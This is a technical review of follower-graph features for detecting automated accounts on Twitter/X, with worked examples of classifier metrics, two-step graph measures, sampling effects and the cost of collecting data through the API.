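# Follower-graph features for detecting automated social media accounts

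## Automated accounts and the information used to detect them

An automated account, or bot, is a social media account on which software does all or most of the posting, following and replying. Most research on bots concerns Twitter, which became X in 2023. Twitter let outside programmers run accounts and collect data through its API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. Facebook's API allowed so little that virtually all studies of bot activity took place on Twitter, as Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) noted in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*. The number of bots is uncertain. In *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) estimated that 9 to 15 per cent of active Twitter accounts were automated, based on a sample of English-language users that they began collecting in October 2015. The estimate is too old to describe X today.

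Software for detecting bots can use an account's profile, its posts, or the network of accounts around it. Network data usually takes much longer to collect than the other two, so it is worth collecting only if it improves detection.

### Kinds of automated account

Some bots are open about being automated. X offers such accounts a label reading "automated", and its *About automated account labels* gives as examples accounts that help people find vaccine appointments or send early warnings of disasters. *On Profiling Bots in Social Media* (2016) describes three types of bot, two of them harmless. Broadcast bots pass on links to news or blogs, and consumption bots supply content such as horoscopes and weather updates. The third type, spam bots, spreads malicious links or aggressively promotes irrelevant material.

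Fake followers are accounts that dealers create in bulk and sell to customers who want to look popular. For *Fame for sale* (2015), Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues ordered 3,000 of them from three dealers' websites in April 2013, at $13 to $19 per thousand. Two of the dealers delivered more accounts than the researchers had paid for. Twitter suspended 155 of the third dealer's accounts almost at once.

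Earlier research had found that spammers put links in an unusually large share of their tweets, but most of the purchased fake followers used few. More than 72 per cent of them had links in under 5 per cent of their tweets, compared with 14 per cent of the human accounts. Because a high share of links suggests a spam bot and a low share suggests a fake follower, a detector trained on one kind may take the other's share as a sign of a human account. Cresci and colleagues also found little sign that the fake followers' posting was automated. Any case for calling them automated accounts rests on how they follow others, and their sale in bulk is only indirect evidence that software does the following.

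Political campaigns have used bots too. Gorwa and Guilbeault describe a small network of automated accounts that smeared a candidate in the 2010 Massachusetts special election, and a campaign in Russia a year later that flooded the hashtags activists were using. But people run many fake political accounts by hand. Researchers call these sockpuppets, and journalists tend to call them trolls or, wrongly, bots. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024), in *Social Bots*, point out that coordinated accounts often look normal individually and that not all of them are automated. A tight cluster of accounts found by a network-based method may therefore be evidence of common control but not of automation.

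Some accounts, which researchers call cyborgs, are run partly by a person and partly by software. Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether the term covers a person who schedules tweets in advance, or a broadcaster's account that posts headlines automatically and is occasionally checked by an editor. They find that nobody has settled how much automation makes an account a bot. A dataset with two labels has to assign such accounts to one of them or leave them out. Varol and colleagues let their labellers answer "undecided" and then dropped those accounts, which probably made the remaining ones easier to classify than the accounts a detector has to classify in use.

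### One-way following

X's *Following FAQs* explain that anyone on Twitter can follow an account without its approval, and that the account need not follow back. If an account's posts are protected, however, its owner must approve each follower. Follow links therefore have a direction. If a reader follows a newspaper, a link runs from the reader to the newspaper, and usually none runs the other way. An account's followed accounts are the accounts it follows. Many papers call them "friends", which is confusing because the tie need not be mutual.

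A bot's operator chooses which accounts the bot follows, within the platform's limits. X (2019) allows 400 new follows a day, with further restrictions once an account follows 5,000 others. The operator has much less control over who follows the bot. In *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection*, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025) base their case for network methods on this difference. They argue that the operator of a fake account can easily invent a profile and posts but has little control over the account's place in the network, because other accounts must agree to connect.

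On Twitter, that argument applies only to incoming links, because an account can follow others without their agreement. Even incoming links can be bought, for under two cents each at 2013 prices, and some people follow back everyone who follows them. In *A Network Topology Approach to Bot Classification*, Cornelissen, Barnett and colleagues (2018) expect that a bot followed only by such people can be detected, because it should have an unusually large and dense network. This reasoning is plausible, but it needs to be checked by measuring bots' networks.

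### Profile, content and network features

A detector works from features, which are numbers or yes/no values that a program computes for each account. Features are grouped by the data needed to compute them.

| Family | Data needed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | The account's own record | Age of the account; whether it has a description; number of followers and of followed accounts |
| Content | The account's posts | Share of posts with links; repeated wording; time between posts |
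| Network | Identities or links of other accounts | Share of followed accounts that follow back; average follower count of the followed accounts; whether the account's neighbours follow one another |

Early researchers looked for simple signals. Ferrara (2026), in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, lists profile signals (new accounts that follow far more users than follow them), content signals (repetitive posts from a few sources), and network signals (accounts that form tight groups or have few mutual links).

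A follower count is more usefully treated as a profile feature than as network data, because it comes with the account's own record and doesn't identify any of the followers. Some authors classify such counts differently. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, for example, include the number of accounts followed among their graph features. A list of the followers is network data. Suppose two accounts each have 300 followers and follow 1,000 accounts. Their counts are identical, and only the lists can show that one has mutual links with most of its followers while the other has none, or that one account's followers all follow each other. Collecting the lists also takes separate requests, which Twitter limited far more tightly than requests for profiles.

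The distinction between follower counts and network data affects what a study can prove, because counts alone are already informative. The test set that Cresci and colleagues assembled holds 1,950 fake followers and 1,950 verified humans. On average, the fakes followed about 451 accounts each and the humans about 466, but the fakes had only about 18 followers each, compared with about 916 for the humans. A rule that calls an account fake if it has fewer than 30 followers classified 88 per cent of the set correctly without using a list of followers. A study that counts the number of followers as a network feature could therefore credit the network with accuracy that comes from a single number in the profile.

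Studies also use the word "network" for two different things. The follow graph shows which accounts follow which, while an interaction network consists of retweets, replies or mentions and can be built from posts. Varol and colleagues derived their "network features" from retweets, mentions and co-occurring hashtags. Because of Twitter's API limits, they used no follow data beyond aggregate figures such as counts. Their results may be a good guide to the value of interaction networks, but the study did not test the follow graph.

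The follower graph and the interaction network are not interchangeable. An account that rarely posts will barely appear in an interaction network, however many follow links it has. The fake followers in the set above had about 61 collected tweets each, compared with roughly 1,350 for each human. For a busy spam bot, the interaction network might well be more informative than the follower graph.

### Training and scoring a classifier

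A classifier is a program that assigns each account to a class, in this case automated or human. To train one, researchers compute the features of accounts that are already labelled, and a learning algorithm searches for combinations of values that separate the two groups. The labels come from dealers who sold the accounts, decoy accounts (honeypots) set up to attract bots, or people who look at profiles and decide whether each account is automated. The annotators working for Varol and colleagues agreed with each other about 75 per cent of the time.

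Many of these studies use a random forest, an algorithm that builds many decision trees, each trained on a different random selection of the data. Each tree classifies an account through a series of tests, such as whether it has fewer than 30 followers. The forest's score for an account is the share of trees that classify it as automated. A score of 0.7 therefore means that 70 per cent of the trees classified the account as automated, which is not the same as a 70 per cent chance that it is a bot. Users of Botometer, a public detection tool, misread its scores as probabilities often enough that Yang and colleagues changed the display to a scale from zero to five.

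A fair test uses accounts that were not in the classifier's training data. In cross-validation, researchers split the labelled accounts into parts, usually five or ten, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Because all the parts come from the same collection, a good result does not guarantee that the classifier will detect other kinds of bots or bots from later years.

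Suppose a classifier has sorted 100 accounts, 20 of them automated, with these results:

| | Classified as automated | Classified as human |
|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts | 15 | 5 |
| Human accounts | 10 | 70 |

This is a confusion table, and most of the usual measures come straight from it:

- Accuracy is the share of all accounts that the classifier got right: (15 + 70) / 100 = 0.85.
- Precision is the share of accounts classified as automated that are automated: 15 / 25 = 0.60.
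- Recall is the share of automated accounts that the classifier found: 15 / 20 = 0.75.
- F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true classes and the predicted ones: (15 × 70 − 10 × 5) / √(25 × 20 × 80 × 75) = 0.58. It runs from −1, when every answer is wrong, to 1, when every answer is right. Coin-tossing gives 0 on average.

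If 80% of the accounts in a test set are human, a program that answers "human" every time has an accuracy of 0.80 without finding a single bot, so an accuracy of 0.85 is only 0.05 higher. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, call this program the trivial majority classifier. Its accuracy always equals the share of the larger class. Its MCC is undefined because the formula gives zero divided by zero, but they show that 0 is the sensible value to assign. F1 depends on which class the researcher is trying to find, so this program scores 0 if the target is bots and 0.89 if it is humans.

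The baseline accuracy, achieved by always guessing "human", varies between datasets. The labelled set that Cornelissen and colleagues started from contains 1,747 human and 826 automated accounts, so this guess is right 68 per cent of the time. The set of Cresci and colleagues is half human and half automated, so the same guess is right 50 per cent of the time. An accuracy of 70 per cent would therefore be a modest improvement over the baseline for the second set, but almost no improvement for the first.

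Precision also depends on the mix of accounts. If the classifier in the table kept the same error rates but were tested on 80 bots and 80 humans, it would correctly flag 60 bots and wrongly flag 10 humans, and its precision would rise from 0.60 to 0.86. Balanced test sets therefore overstate the precision a detector would have on a platform where bots are a minority.

A detector can also have high precision but low recall. Cresci and colleagues tested an existing 22-point checklist designed to examine the followers of politicians. Nearly every account it flagged was fake (precision 0.97), but it missed about 94 of every 100 fakes (recall 0.06). Its accuracy was 0.55, barely better than guessing.

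The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is a common measure that cannot be calculated from the table. A classifier that gives scores needs a threshold above which an account counts as automated, and each threshold produces a different table. The AUC covers all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen automated account scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A high AUC means that the classifier ranks accounts well, but how many humans it would wrongly flag still depends on the threshold and on how common bots are.

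### What the follow graph would have to add

Interest in the follow graph has grown partly because the alternatives look weaker. According to *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), bots can now generate text so human-like that traditional content-based detection no longer works, and platforms have made other kinds of data harder to get. Yang and colleagues consider network structure very informative but very slow to fetch, and note that X ended free API access in 2023.

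The follow graph is worth collecting if it improves a classifier that already uses profiles and posts to separate automated accounts from human ones, by enough to justify the requests, time and money needed to collect it. A classifier that uses only the graph can show that the graph contains a signal. To show that this signal adds to what the profiles and posts already provide, researchers have to classify the same accounts with and without the graph, and the version without it should still include follower counts.

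## What is measured in a two-step follower graph

A two-step follower graph covers the accounts within two follow links of one account, called the ego. Researchers build it from lists because Twitter's API returned either a list of the accounts that a given account follows or a list of its followers. The choice of lists limits what researchers can measure, and several standard measures depend heavily on which lists are missing.

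### Building the graph

Researchers first choose whether to collect followers or followed accounts at each step. Cornelissen and colleagues collected followed accounts at both steps because they wanted to study whom the ego follows, whether those accounts follow it back, and whether they follow each other. Researchers can also collect followers at both steps, or followers at one step and followed accounts at the other. In *The Many Faces of Link Fraud*, Shah, Lamba and colleagues (2017) bought followers for empty accounts, collected those followers, and then collected everyone else the followers followed. They called the result a boomerang network. Hanneman and Riddle write in their online textbook, *Introduction to social network methods*, that no single definition of an ego's neighbourhood is right for every research question.

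A program that collects only followed accounts detects a follower of the ego only if the ego also follows that account. A bot with 5,000 bought followers, none of which it follows, could therefore have the same graph as a bot with no followers.

With followed accounts as the direction, the procedure is:

1. Fetch the list of accounts that the ego follows.
2. Fetch the list of accounts that each of those accounts follows.
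3. Merge the repeats, so that an account named in several lists appears once in the graph.
4. Draw one link for every entry in every list.

Suppose E follows A, B and C. A follows B, C and X; B follows A, X and Y; and C follows X, Y and E. The four lists hold 12 entries, so the graph has 12 links between 6 accounts (E, A, B, C, X and Y) after repeated names are merged. The program never fetches the lists of X and Y, so the graph records that three accounts follow X but not whom X follows.

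Hanneman and Riddle define a two-step neighbourhood as including all the connections among its members. By that definition the graph is incomplete, and completing it would require the lists of all the outermost accounts, the same lists a third step would need.

A third step is impractical because the graph grows so quickly. *Information Network or Social Network?* (Myers, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) analysed the complete follow graph of Twitter's 175 million active users in the second half of 2012. A typical user who followed 100 accounts reached about 367,000 distinct accounts at the second step, and a third step would require a list for each of them. It would also make the graph less specific to the ego, because the average distance from one account to another was only 4.05 links. Three steps would take in much of Twitter, so the graphs of unrelated egos would largely overlap.

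Going from one step to two needs no extra lists. A program that works from lists has to fetch A's list to find out whether A follows B, and that list also includes X.

### The measures

Let n be the number of accounts in the graph, m the number of links, and d the number of accounts that the ego follows. Let L be the total number of entries in the second-step lists and u the number of distinct accounts in those lists. An account's degree is the number of accounts it is linked to in either direction. Its in-degree is the number of accounts in the graph that follow it, and its out-degree is the number of accounts in the graph that it follows.

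| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Size | n | 6 |
| Density | m / (n(n − 1)) | 12 / 30 = 0.40 |
| Duplication | 1 − u / L | 1 − 6 / 9 = 0.33 |
| Reciprocity | Links that have a link in the opposite direction / m | 4 / 12 = 0.33 |
| Bidirectional link ratio | Followed accounts that follow the ego back / d | 1 / 3 = 0.33 |
| Local clustering coefficient | Linked pairs of the ego's neighbours / all pairs of its neighbours | 2 / 3 = 0.67 |
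| Global clustering coefficient, or transitivity | 3 × triangles / connected triples | 12 / 25 = 0.48 |
| In-degree centralisation | Sum over accounts of (highest in-degree − own in-degree) / (n − 1)² | 6 / 25 = 0.24 |
| Degree assortativity | Correlation between the degrees at the two ends of a link | −0.56 |
| Articulation points | Number of accounts whose removal would split the graph | 0 |

Clustering, assortativity and articulation points in the table are calculated on an undirected graph, where a mutual pair counts as one link. This graph has ten links, four triangles (E-A-B, E-A-C, A-B-X and A-C-X) and 25 connected triples (an account together with two of its neighbours).

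Centralisation is 0 if every account has the same number of followers within the graph. It is 1 if one account has all the others as followers and no other links exist. Researchers can calculate it from out-degrees in the same way.

Assortativity is positive if well-connected accounts tend to link to each other, and negative if they tend to link to poorly connected ones. If j and k are the degrees at the two ends of a link, and each link is counted once in each direction, the correlation is (mean of jk − (mean of j)²) / (mean of j² − (mean of j)²). In the example, this is (12 − 12.25) / (12.7 − 12.25) = −0.56.

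The example has no articulation points because at least two accounts follow each of X and Y. If only C followed Y, removing C would cut Y off, and C would be an articulation point.

Duplication and clustering both rise when an ego's neighbours have a lot in common, so they are easy to confuse. Clustering depends on whether the neighbours follow each other, while duplication depends on whether they follow the same accounts. A hundred neighbours who don't follow each other but all follow the same ten newspapers would produce very high duplication and no clustering. Duplication isn't a standard textbook measure, but the closest one in Hanneman and Riddle is "reach efficiency", the number of accounts reached in two steps relative to the number of direct contacts. It is low if an ego's neighbours have few contacts that the ego lacks.

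Studies differ in how they name and calculate these measures. The "reciprocity score" of Varol and colleagues is the bidirectional link ratio, a property of one account, whereas reciprocity in the table describes a whole graph. *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (2017) measures reciprocity as the ratio of followers to followed accounts. That ratio comes from two profile counts, so it can't show whether any links are mutual.

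Density depends on whether the graph includes the ego. Shah and colleagues include it. *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2011) leaves it out of the neighbourhoods it studies. In the one-step graph of the example, E, A, B and C have 7 of 12 possible links, a density of 0.58. Without E, there are 3 of 6 possible links, a density of 0.50.

Density and transitivity tend to rise together, because a graph with more links has more triangles by chance. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (Chen, Pacheco and colleagues, 2020) corrected for this by shuffling each graph's links 30 times, keeping every account's degree the same, and dividing the real transitivity by the average transitivity of the shuffled versions. Without such a correction, a classifier that uses both measures may count much of the same information twice.

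### How the missing lists affect the measures

The program fetches only d + 1 lists, one for the ego and one for each followed account. Each of these accounts can follow at most n − 1 others in the graph, so the graph has at most (d + 1)(n − 1) links. Dividing by the n(n − 1) possible links gives an upper limit on density:

density ≤ (d + 1) / n

In the example, the limit is 4 / 6 = 0.67. For an ego that follows 100 accounts and has 367,000 accounts in its graph, it is about 0.0003. The limit follows from the definitions alone and applies equally to bots and humans.

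In a large graph, density is usually far below the limit. If the second-step lists are long, the number of links, d + L, is close to L, and the number of accounts is close to u, which equals L(1 − q), where q is duplication. Density is therefore roughly 1 / (L(1 − q)²).

L is the sum of the followed counts shown in the profiles of the accounts the ego follows, so a program that has the ego's list can compute L without fetching any second-step lists. Only q requires those lists. Density therefore combines a number available from profiles with one that is harder to collect, and the first can easily have the larger effect. If an ego follows 100 accounts that each follow 500 others, with no duplication, the density is about 0.00002. If the 100 accounts each follow 5,000 others and half the entries are repeats, the density is about 0.000008. The second ego's graph is less dense even though its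 neighbours overlap much more. To find out whether overlap separates bots from humans, it would be better to measure duplication directly, or at least to compare densities only between egos with similar d and L.

Duplication has its own weakness, because a single very long list can dominate it. In 2012 half of Twitter's active users followed 39 accounts or fewer, but Barack Obama's account followed more than 600,000. Suppose an ego's second-step lists hold 50,000 entries with duplication of 0.5. If the ego follows just one more account, and its list adds 600,000 new names, duplication falls to about 0.04. Shah and colleagues set a limit of 100,000 friends and followers for each account they collected around, to keep data collection manageable. Such a limit also reduces the problem, as would leaving out the longest lists.

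Several other measures are affected by the lists of the outermost accounts being absent:

- Reciprocity is too low. Five of the 12 links in the example point to X or Y, and the program has no way of knowing whether X or Y returns them. Among the other seven links, four have a link in the opposite direction, so reciprocity there is 0.57 instead of 0.33. In a large graph nearly all links point outwards, and reciprocity is close to 0 for almost any ego.
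- Out-degree centralisation in the example is 0.24, the same as the in-degree figure, but it comes entirely from X and Y. They appear to follow nobody, while the other four accounts follow three each.
- Assortativity tends to be negative, because followed accounts with hundreds of links connect mostly to outermost accounts with one or two.
- The number of articulation points can't exceed d + 1. Every followed account with at least one entry that appears nowhere else in the graph is an articulation point, so if duplication is low the number may be little more than a restatement of d.

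The bidirectional link ratio doesn't have this problem, and neither does local clustering among the accounts the ego follows, because the program has every list needed to compute them.

### Why a bot's graph might differ from a person's

People's friends are often friends with each other because people meet through the same places, jobs and interests. Ugander and colleagues measured this overlap for all 721 million active users in May 2011 of Facebook, where every friendship is mutual. For users with 100 friends, 14 per cent of the possible pairs of friends were friends with each other. Users with 500 friends had, on average, a core of at least 54 friends who were each linked to at least 53 others in the core. Clustering dropped sharply among users close to the limit of 5,000 friends, which the researchers attributed to more indiscriminate friending.

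Twitter's follower graph resembles Facebook's if only mutual links are kept. Myers and colleagues found average local clustering of about 0.14 for users with 100 mutual links, nearly the same as on Facebook. One-way links differ because people also use them to follow news outlets and celebrities. About 42 per cent of all follow links were reciprocated, but more than 30 per cent of active users had no mutual links. A bidirectional link ratio of 0 is therefore common and, on its own, weak evidence of automation.

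A bot has no friends from work or school. Cornelissen and colleagues start from a simple bot that follows accounts at random. Its operator could easily make these choices look more natural, for example by preferring popular accounts. But the operator has no more control over links among the bot's neighbours than over who follows the bot, so the researchers think the structure around the bot should be hard to fake.

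The argument is convincing for follow-backs but much less so for the rest of the graph. A graph of followed accounts depends on the ego's list and on the lists of the accounts on it. If a bot follows the same 200 accounts as a real person, it gets almost the same graph, including the density, the duplication and the links among neighbours. Only the links back to the ego can differ. The operator can choose neighbours who are already connected, without controlling how they connect.

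Real people can also have graphs that look random. Myers and colleagues found that the 20th account a user followed had about 500,000 followers on average, while the 1,000th had about 70,000. They suggest that new users follow celebrities first and find a community later. A new user's neighbours may therefore have few links to each other, like those of a bot that follows accounts at random. A classifier that uses sparse graphs as a sign of automation could partly be detecting new accounts, and account age is already available in the profile.

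### Sparse graphs and dense graphs

If bots follow accounts at random, their neighbours should rarely follow each other. Jeong, Noh and colleagues (2016), in *Follow Spam Detection based on Cascaded Social Information*, found this pattern among follow spammers, accounts that follow large numbers of people in the hope of being followed back. They compared 1,000 spammers with 1,000 legitimate users in Twitter data from 2009, counting triads, which are groups of three connected accounts. There are 13 kinds of triad, depending on which links are present and which way they point. (The paper describes its method as two-hop, but the triads come from the links among the ego and its direct neighbours.)

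The spammers had fewer triads overall, which Jeong and colleagues attribute to random following. The only notable kind the spammers had more of was the one in which an account follows two others that aren't linked to each other. That excess is hard to interpret because the spammers followed more accounts, about 867 on average compared with 462 for legitimate users. There are about 375,000 pairs among 867 accounts and about 106,000 among 462, so a spammer would have more unlinked pairs even if it chose accounts just as a person does. The shortage of other triads is better evidence of sparseness, because the spammers had fewer of them despite having more neighbours.

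Varol and colleagues also found signs of indiscriminate following. They collected follow links separately to describe the accounts their classifier had scored. Accounts with human-like scores had higher bidirectional link ratios. Most accounts with bot scores above 0.8 had ratios below 0.2, with a small rise near 1. The researchers thought this rise might come from botnets whose members follow each other. Because the scores came from the classifier, any error in them carries over to this comparison.

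There are also reasons to expect dense graphs. Many Twitter users regarded following back as good manners, according to *Nepotistic Relationships in Twitter and their Impact on Rank Prestige Algorithms* (2010), so spammers could gain followers by following people in bulk. The users most responsive to spammers were real, active people, whom researchers call social capitalists. Some of them systematically follow others in the hope of a follow-back. Social capitalists made up 70 per cent of the users with more than 10,000 followers in the network examined in *Identifying the Community Roles of Social Capitalists in the Twitter Network* (2014). If such users also follow each other, a bot that relies on them for followers will have tightly linked neighbours. Bots can also follow one another, as those in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) did.

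The limit on density makes it almost impossible for a two-step follower graph to be both large and dense in absolute terms. If a bot follows 500 accounts and its graph contains 500,000, density can't be higher than about 0.001. Cornelissen and colleagues expect a large, dense graph around a bot with follow-back followers, which makes sense only if "dense" means dense for a graph of that size.

Shah and colleagues found both patterns among purchased followers. They bought 1,000 followers for each of 16 empty accounts, using two accounts per service across eight services. Four "premium" services only sold followers, which the researchers concluded came from accounts created for the purpose. The four "freemium" services also offered free followers to users who handed over their login details, then used those users' accounts to follow each other and the paying customers.

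| | Premium services | Freemium services |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the one-step graph | 0.0003 to 0.002 | 0.061 to 0.068 |
| Transitivity of the one-step graph | 0 to 0.001 | 0.288 to 0.305 |
| Reciprocity of the one-step graph | 0 | 0.408 to 0.416 |
| Density of links from the followers to the accounts they follow | 0.012 to 0.014 | 0.002 to 0.003 |

The premium followers rarely followed each other, so the graph around a customer was close to a star. The freemium followers were much closer to a clique, in which everybody follows everybody. The order reverses in the last row, which covers the boomerang network. The services reused the premium accounts for one customer after another, so those accounts followed very similar lists of accounts, whereas the freemium accounts belonged to real people who also followed accounts of their own choosing. Whether fake followers look sparse or dense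 therefore depends on the kind of service and on which step the researcher measures. The customer is the ego in all these graphs, so they don't show what a graph around a fake follower would look like.

One way to handle both patterns is to look for graphs that are unusual in either direction. *A Survey on Social Media Anomaly Detection* (2016) describes the OddBall algorithm, which is based on the observation that the number of links in a one-step graph grows roughly as the number of accounts raised to a power between 1 and 2. The power is 1 for a star and 2 for a clique. OddBall fits a curve to many egos and flags those far above or below it. *Anomaly detection in online social networks* (2016) also lists near-stars and near-cliques as possible signs of anomalous behaviour.

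This approach accounts for network size, unlike a plain comparison of densities, but an unusual network does not necessarily belong to an automated account, and the method works poorly if the network doesn't follow the assumed curve. In studies of bots, average density can also hide the two patterns. If half the bots in a sample had stars and half had cliques, their average density might match that of humans, even though a decision tree with two thresholds could separate bots from humans well.

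Density also varies between communities. Chen and colleagues ran 15 Twitter bots with identical software from July to December 2019. The bots were in five groups of three, and each group began by following a different news source, along with five accounts that the source followed and five of its followers. After five months, the bots that had started with Breitbart News were in significantly denser graphs than those that had started with *USA Today*. The difference in transitivity remained after the correction for density. The groups were small, and the researchers estimated each graph from a sample of 100 neighbours. Even so, the experiment shows that bots running the same software can end up in quite different graphs. If a dataset's bots come mostly from partisan politics and its humans from elsewhere, a classifier could appear to detect automation when it has only learned to recognise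 the community.

### Evidence on duplication

Few studies have measured duplication directly, and those that have describe whole populations. On Facebook, Ugander and colleagues found that users with 100 friends had 40,300 entries in their friends' lists, not counting themselves, but only 27,500 distinct people, so duplication was about 0.32. On Twitter, Myers and colleagues found practically no difference between the number of entries and the number of distinct accounts for users with fewer than about 100 links, so average duplication was close to 0.

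The gap in duplication between Twitter and Facebook is surprising, given how similar their clustering is. Accounts with very long following lists may explain much of it. Each additional account that a Twitter user followed added an average of 3,573 new second-step accounts, nearly a hundred times the 39 accounts that the median user followed. These averages are weak evidence about overlap among the ordinary accounts in a person's list, but they suggest that low duplication is normal on Twitter and that a value like Facebook's would be a poor benchmark for a human account there.

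The totals that Shah and colleagues give allow a rough estimate of duplication in purchased followers' lists. Nearly every link in a boomerang network is an entry in one of these lists, so duplication is approximately 1 minus the ratio of accounts to links. This is between 0.92 and 0.97 for the premium services and about 0.5 for the freemium services. Devumi, a premium service, delivered 2,679 distinct followers whose lists held about 2.5 million entries but named only about 68,000 accounts. The premium followers therefore had extremely similar lists and almost no links to each other, a combination that clustering alone would miss.

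Those figures describe customers' followers. A graph that starts from a fake follower and uses followed accounts would instead contain the lists of accounts the customers follow, and the customers might have nothing in common except that they bought followers. High duplication is more likely in such a graph if bots follow other bots with similar lists. *Discovery, Retrieval, and Analysis of 'Star Wars' botnet in Twitter* (2017) describes a botnet in which a third of the bots' follow links went to other bots in the network and many of the bots followed the same outside accounts.

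The evidence that duplication separates bots from humans is indirect, because none of these studies compared duplication in labelled bots and labelled humans. A fair test would compare bot and human egos that follow similar numbers of accounts and have similar totals of second-step entries, and would treat very long lists the same way in both groups.

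## What it costs to collect a follower graph

A two-step graph requires hundreds of lists for a single account, and the platform controls how fast outsiders can fetch them and at what price. Until 2023, Twitter's API was free but limited the number of requests, so the main constraint was time. X now charges for every name in a list, which makes price the main constraint.

### Twitter's request limits

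Cresci and colleagues worked out how many API requests it takes to check an account's followers for fakes. They ignored computation, which they considered negligible compared with fetching the data. One request returned up to 100 profiles, 200 posts from one account's timeline, or 5,000 identifiers from one list of followers or followed accounts.

Suppose the account under investigation has f followers, and follower i has tᵢ posts and fᵢ followers, and follows φᵢ accounts. The sums below run over all f followers, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

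| Data | Requests | Minimum | Maximum | Allowed per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles (Class A) | ⌈f / 100⌉ | ⌈f / 100⌉ | ⌈f / 100⌉ | 12 |
| Timelines (Class B) | Σ ⌈tᵢ / 200⌉ | f | 16f | 12 |
| Relationships (Class C) | Σ (⌈fᵢ / 5,000⌉ + ⌈φᵢ / 5,000⌉) | 2f | No fixed maximum | 1 |

Fetching the original list of followers takes another ⌈f / 5,000⌉ requests. Twitter returned at most 3,200 posts per account, which limited the number of requests for a timeline, but follower lists had no such limit. The singer Katy Perry had the most followers on Twitter at the time, about 60 million. Fetching both lists for an account with that many followers that also followed 60 million others would take 12,000 requests per list, or 24,000 in total (the paper gives 22,000). At one request a minute, that would take almost 17 days.

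A program could halve this time by fetching both lists in parallel. Under X's *Rate limits* for the old API, follower lists and followed lists had separate allowances of 15 requests per 15 minutes each. Profiles and timelines also had their own allowances, so the total time depended on the slowest kind of data, nearly always the lists.

Cresci and colleagues put each classifier in the class of its most expensive feature. They recommended Class A classifiers for large-scale use, since these were almost as accurate on their data. For the follower graph, though, Class C is too broad. Three of its four features are the average follower count of the accounts an ego follows, their average number of posts, and the ratio of the ego's followed accounts to their median follower count. Computing these takes one list and a few requests for profiles. The fourth feature, the bidirectional link ratio, takes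 two lists. A two-step graph takes a list for every neighbour, which the formula in the table does not include. For an ego that follows d accounts, where account j follows φⱼ others, the number of requests is:

⌈d / 5,000⌉ + Σ ⌈φⱼ / 5,000⌉

An ego that follows 400 accounts therefore needs 401 requests if each list fits in one. At one request a minute, collection takes about 6.7 hours. For a dataset of 2,000 such egos, the times on one credential (the keys that identify a program to the API) are:

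| Data for 2,000 accounts | Requests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 20 | Under 2 minutes |
| Timelines | 2,000 to 32,000 | 2.8 to 44 hours |
| Follower and followed lists, one request each | 4,000 | 1.4 days in parallel |
| Two-step graphs of followed accounts | 802,000 | 557 days |

The two-step graph takes 400 times as long to collect as the two lists needed for the bidirectional link ratio. That ratio was the most informative single feature that Cresci and colleagues examined, so the rest of the graph would have to add a lot of information to justify the extra time.

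Collection would take 557 days only if the 2,000 egos had no neighbours in common. If hundreds of them follow the same celebrity, a program needs to fetch that celebrity's list only once. Ten credentials would also cut the time to eight weeks. During a collection that runs for months, accounts follow and unfollow each other and Twitter suspends some of the bots, so a neighbour's list fetched in the tenth month may describe a different network from the ego's list fetched in the first.

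### Collecting less

Beskow and Carley (2020), in *You Are Known by Your Friends*, built bot detectors that use different amounts of data. Collecting the data for 250 accounts took much longer when a detector needed data about each account's neighbours.

| Data collected | Time for 250 accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|
| Profile and one post | 1.9 seconds | 0.008 seconds |
| Profile and timeline | 3.7 minutes | 0.9 seconds |
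| Profile, timeline and followers' timelines | 20 hours | 4.8 minutes |

Even the 20 hours depended on two shortcuts. Beskow and Carley sampled at most 250 followers of each account, and at the second step they collected the followers' timelines instead of their follower lists. If all 250 accounts had at least 250 followers, the program would have fetched 62,500 timelines in 20 hours, or about 52 a minute. Fetching 62,500 follower lists at one a minute would have taken 43 days.

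Timelines produce an interaction network instead of a follow graph. They show who talks to whom, but not how much accounts' followed lists duplicate each other or whether two quiet accounts follow each other. Results from this design are therefore evidence about a mixed network, with follow links at the first step and interactions at the second.

Varol and colleagues left follower lists out of Botometer because Twitter's API allowed each credential only one list a minute. At that rate, a user would have waited nearly seven hours for a two-step graph of an account that follows 400 others. Even a feature that needed only one list would have limited each credential to checking one account a minute.

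Researchers can also save time by collecting graphs only for doubtful accounts. Cresci and colleagues suggest checking all followers with a profile classifier, then using Class B or Class C features to get stronger evidence about the most suspicious ones. If the profile classifier left 100 of the 2,000 egos in doubt, collecting their two-step graphs would have taken 28 days at Twitter's old limits, instead of 557 days for all 2,000. To judge whether that was worthwhile, researchers would need to measure how much the graph improves accuracy on those 100 accounts, because an average over all 2,000 would mostly reflect accounts that the profile classifier already gets right.

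### How sampling changes the graph

Sampling reduces the amount of data to collect, but it also changes the measures. Suppose an account follows 400 others, none of which follow each other. Each of the 400 follows 500 accounts, and every account in those lists appears in exactly two of them. A program that fetches only 100 of the lists, chosen at random, will detect the repetition for about 6 per cent of all the listed accounts, because both lists containing an account must be in the sample.

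| | All 400 lists | 100 sampled lists |
|---|---|---|
| Second-step entries | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Size | 100,401 | About 43,900 |
| Duplication | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Density | 0.000020 | 0.000026 |

The program fetches a quarter of the lists, but the graph shrinks only to 44 per cent of its full size, because an outermost account drops out only if the program skips both lists that include it. Duplication drops much more sharply than graph size. Density rises because the number of possible links falls faster than the number of actual links. If the lists had no accounts in common, density would have risen fourfold.

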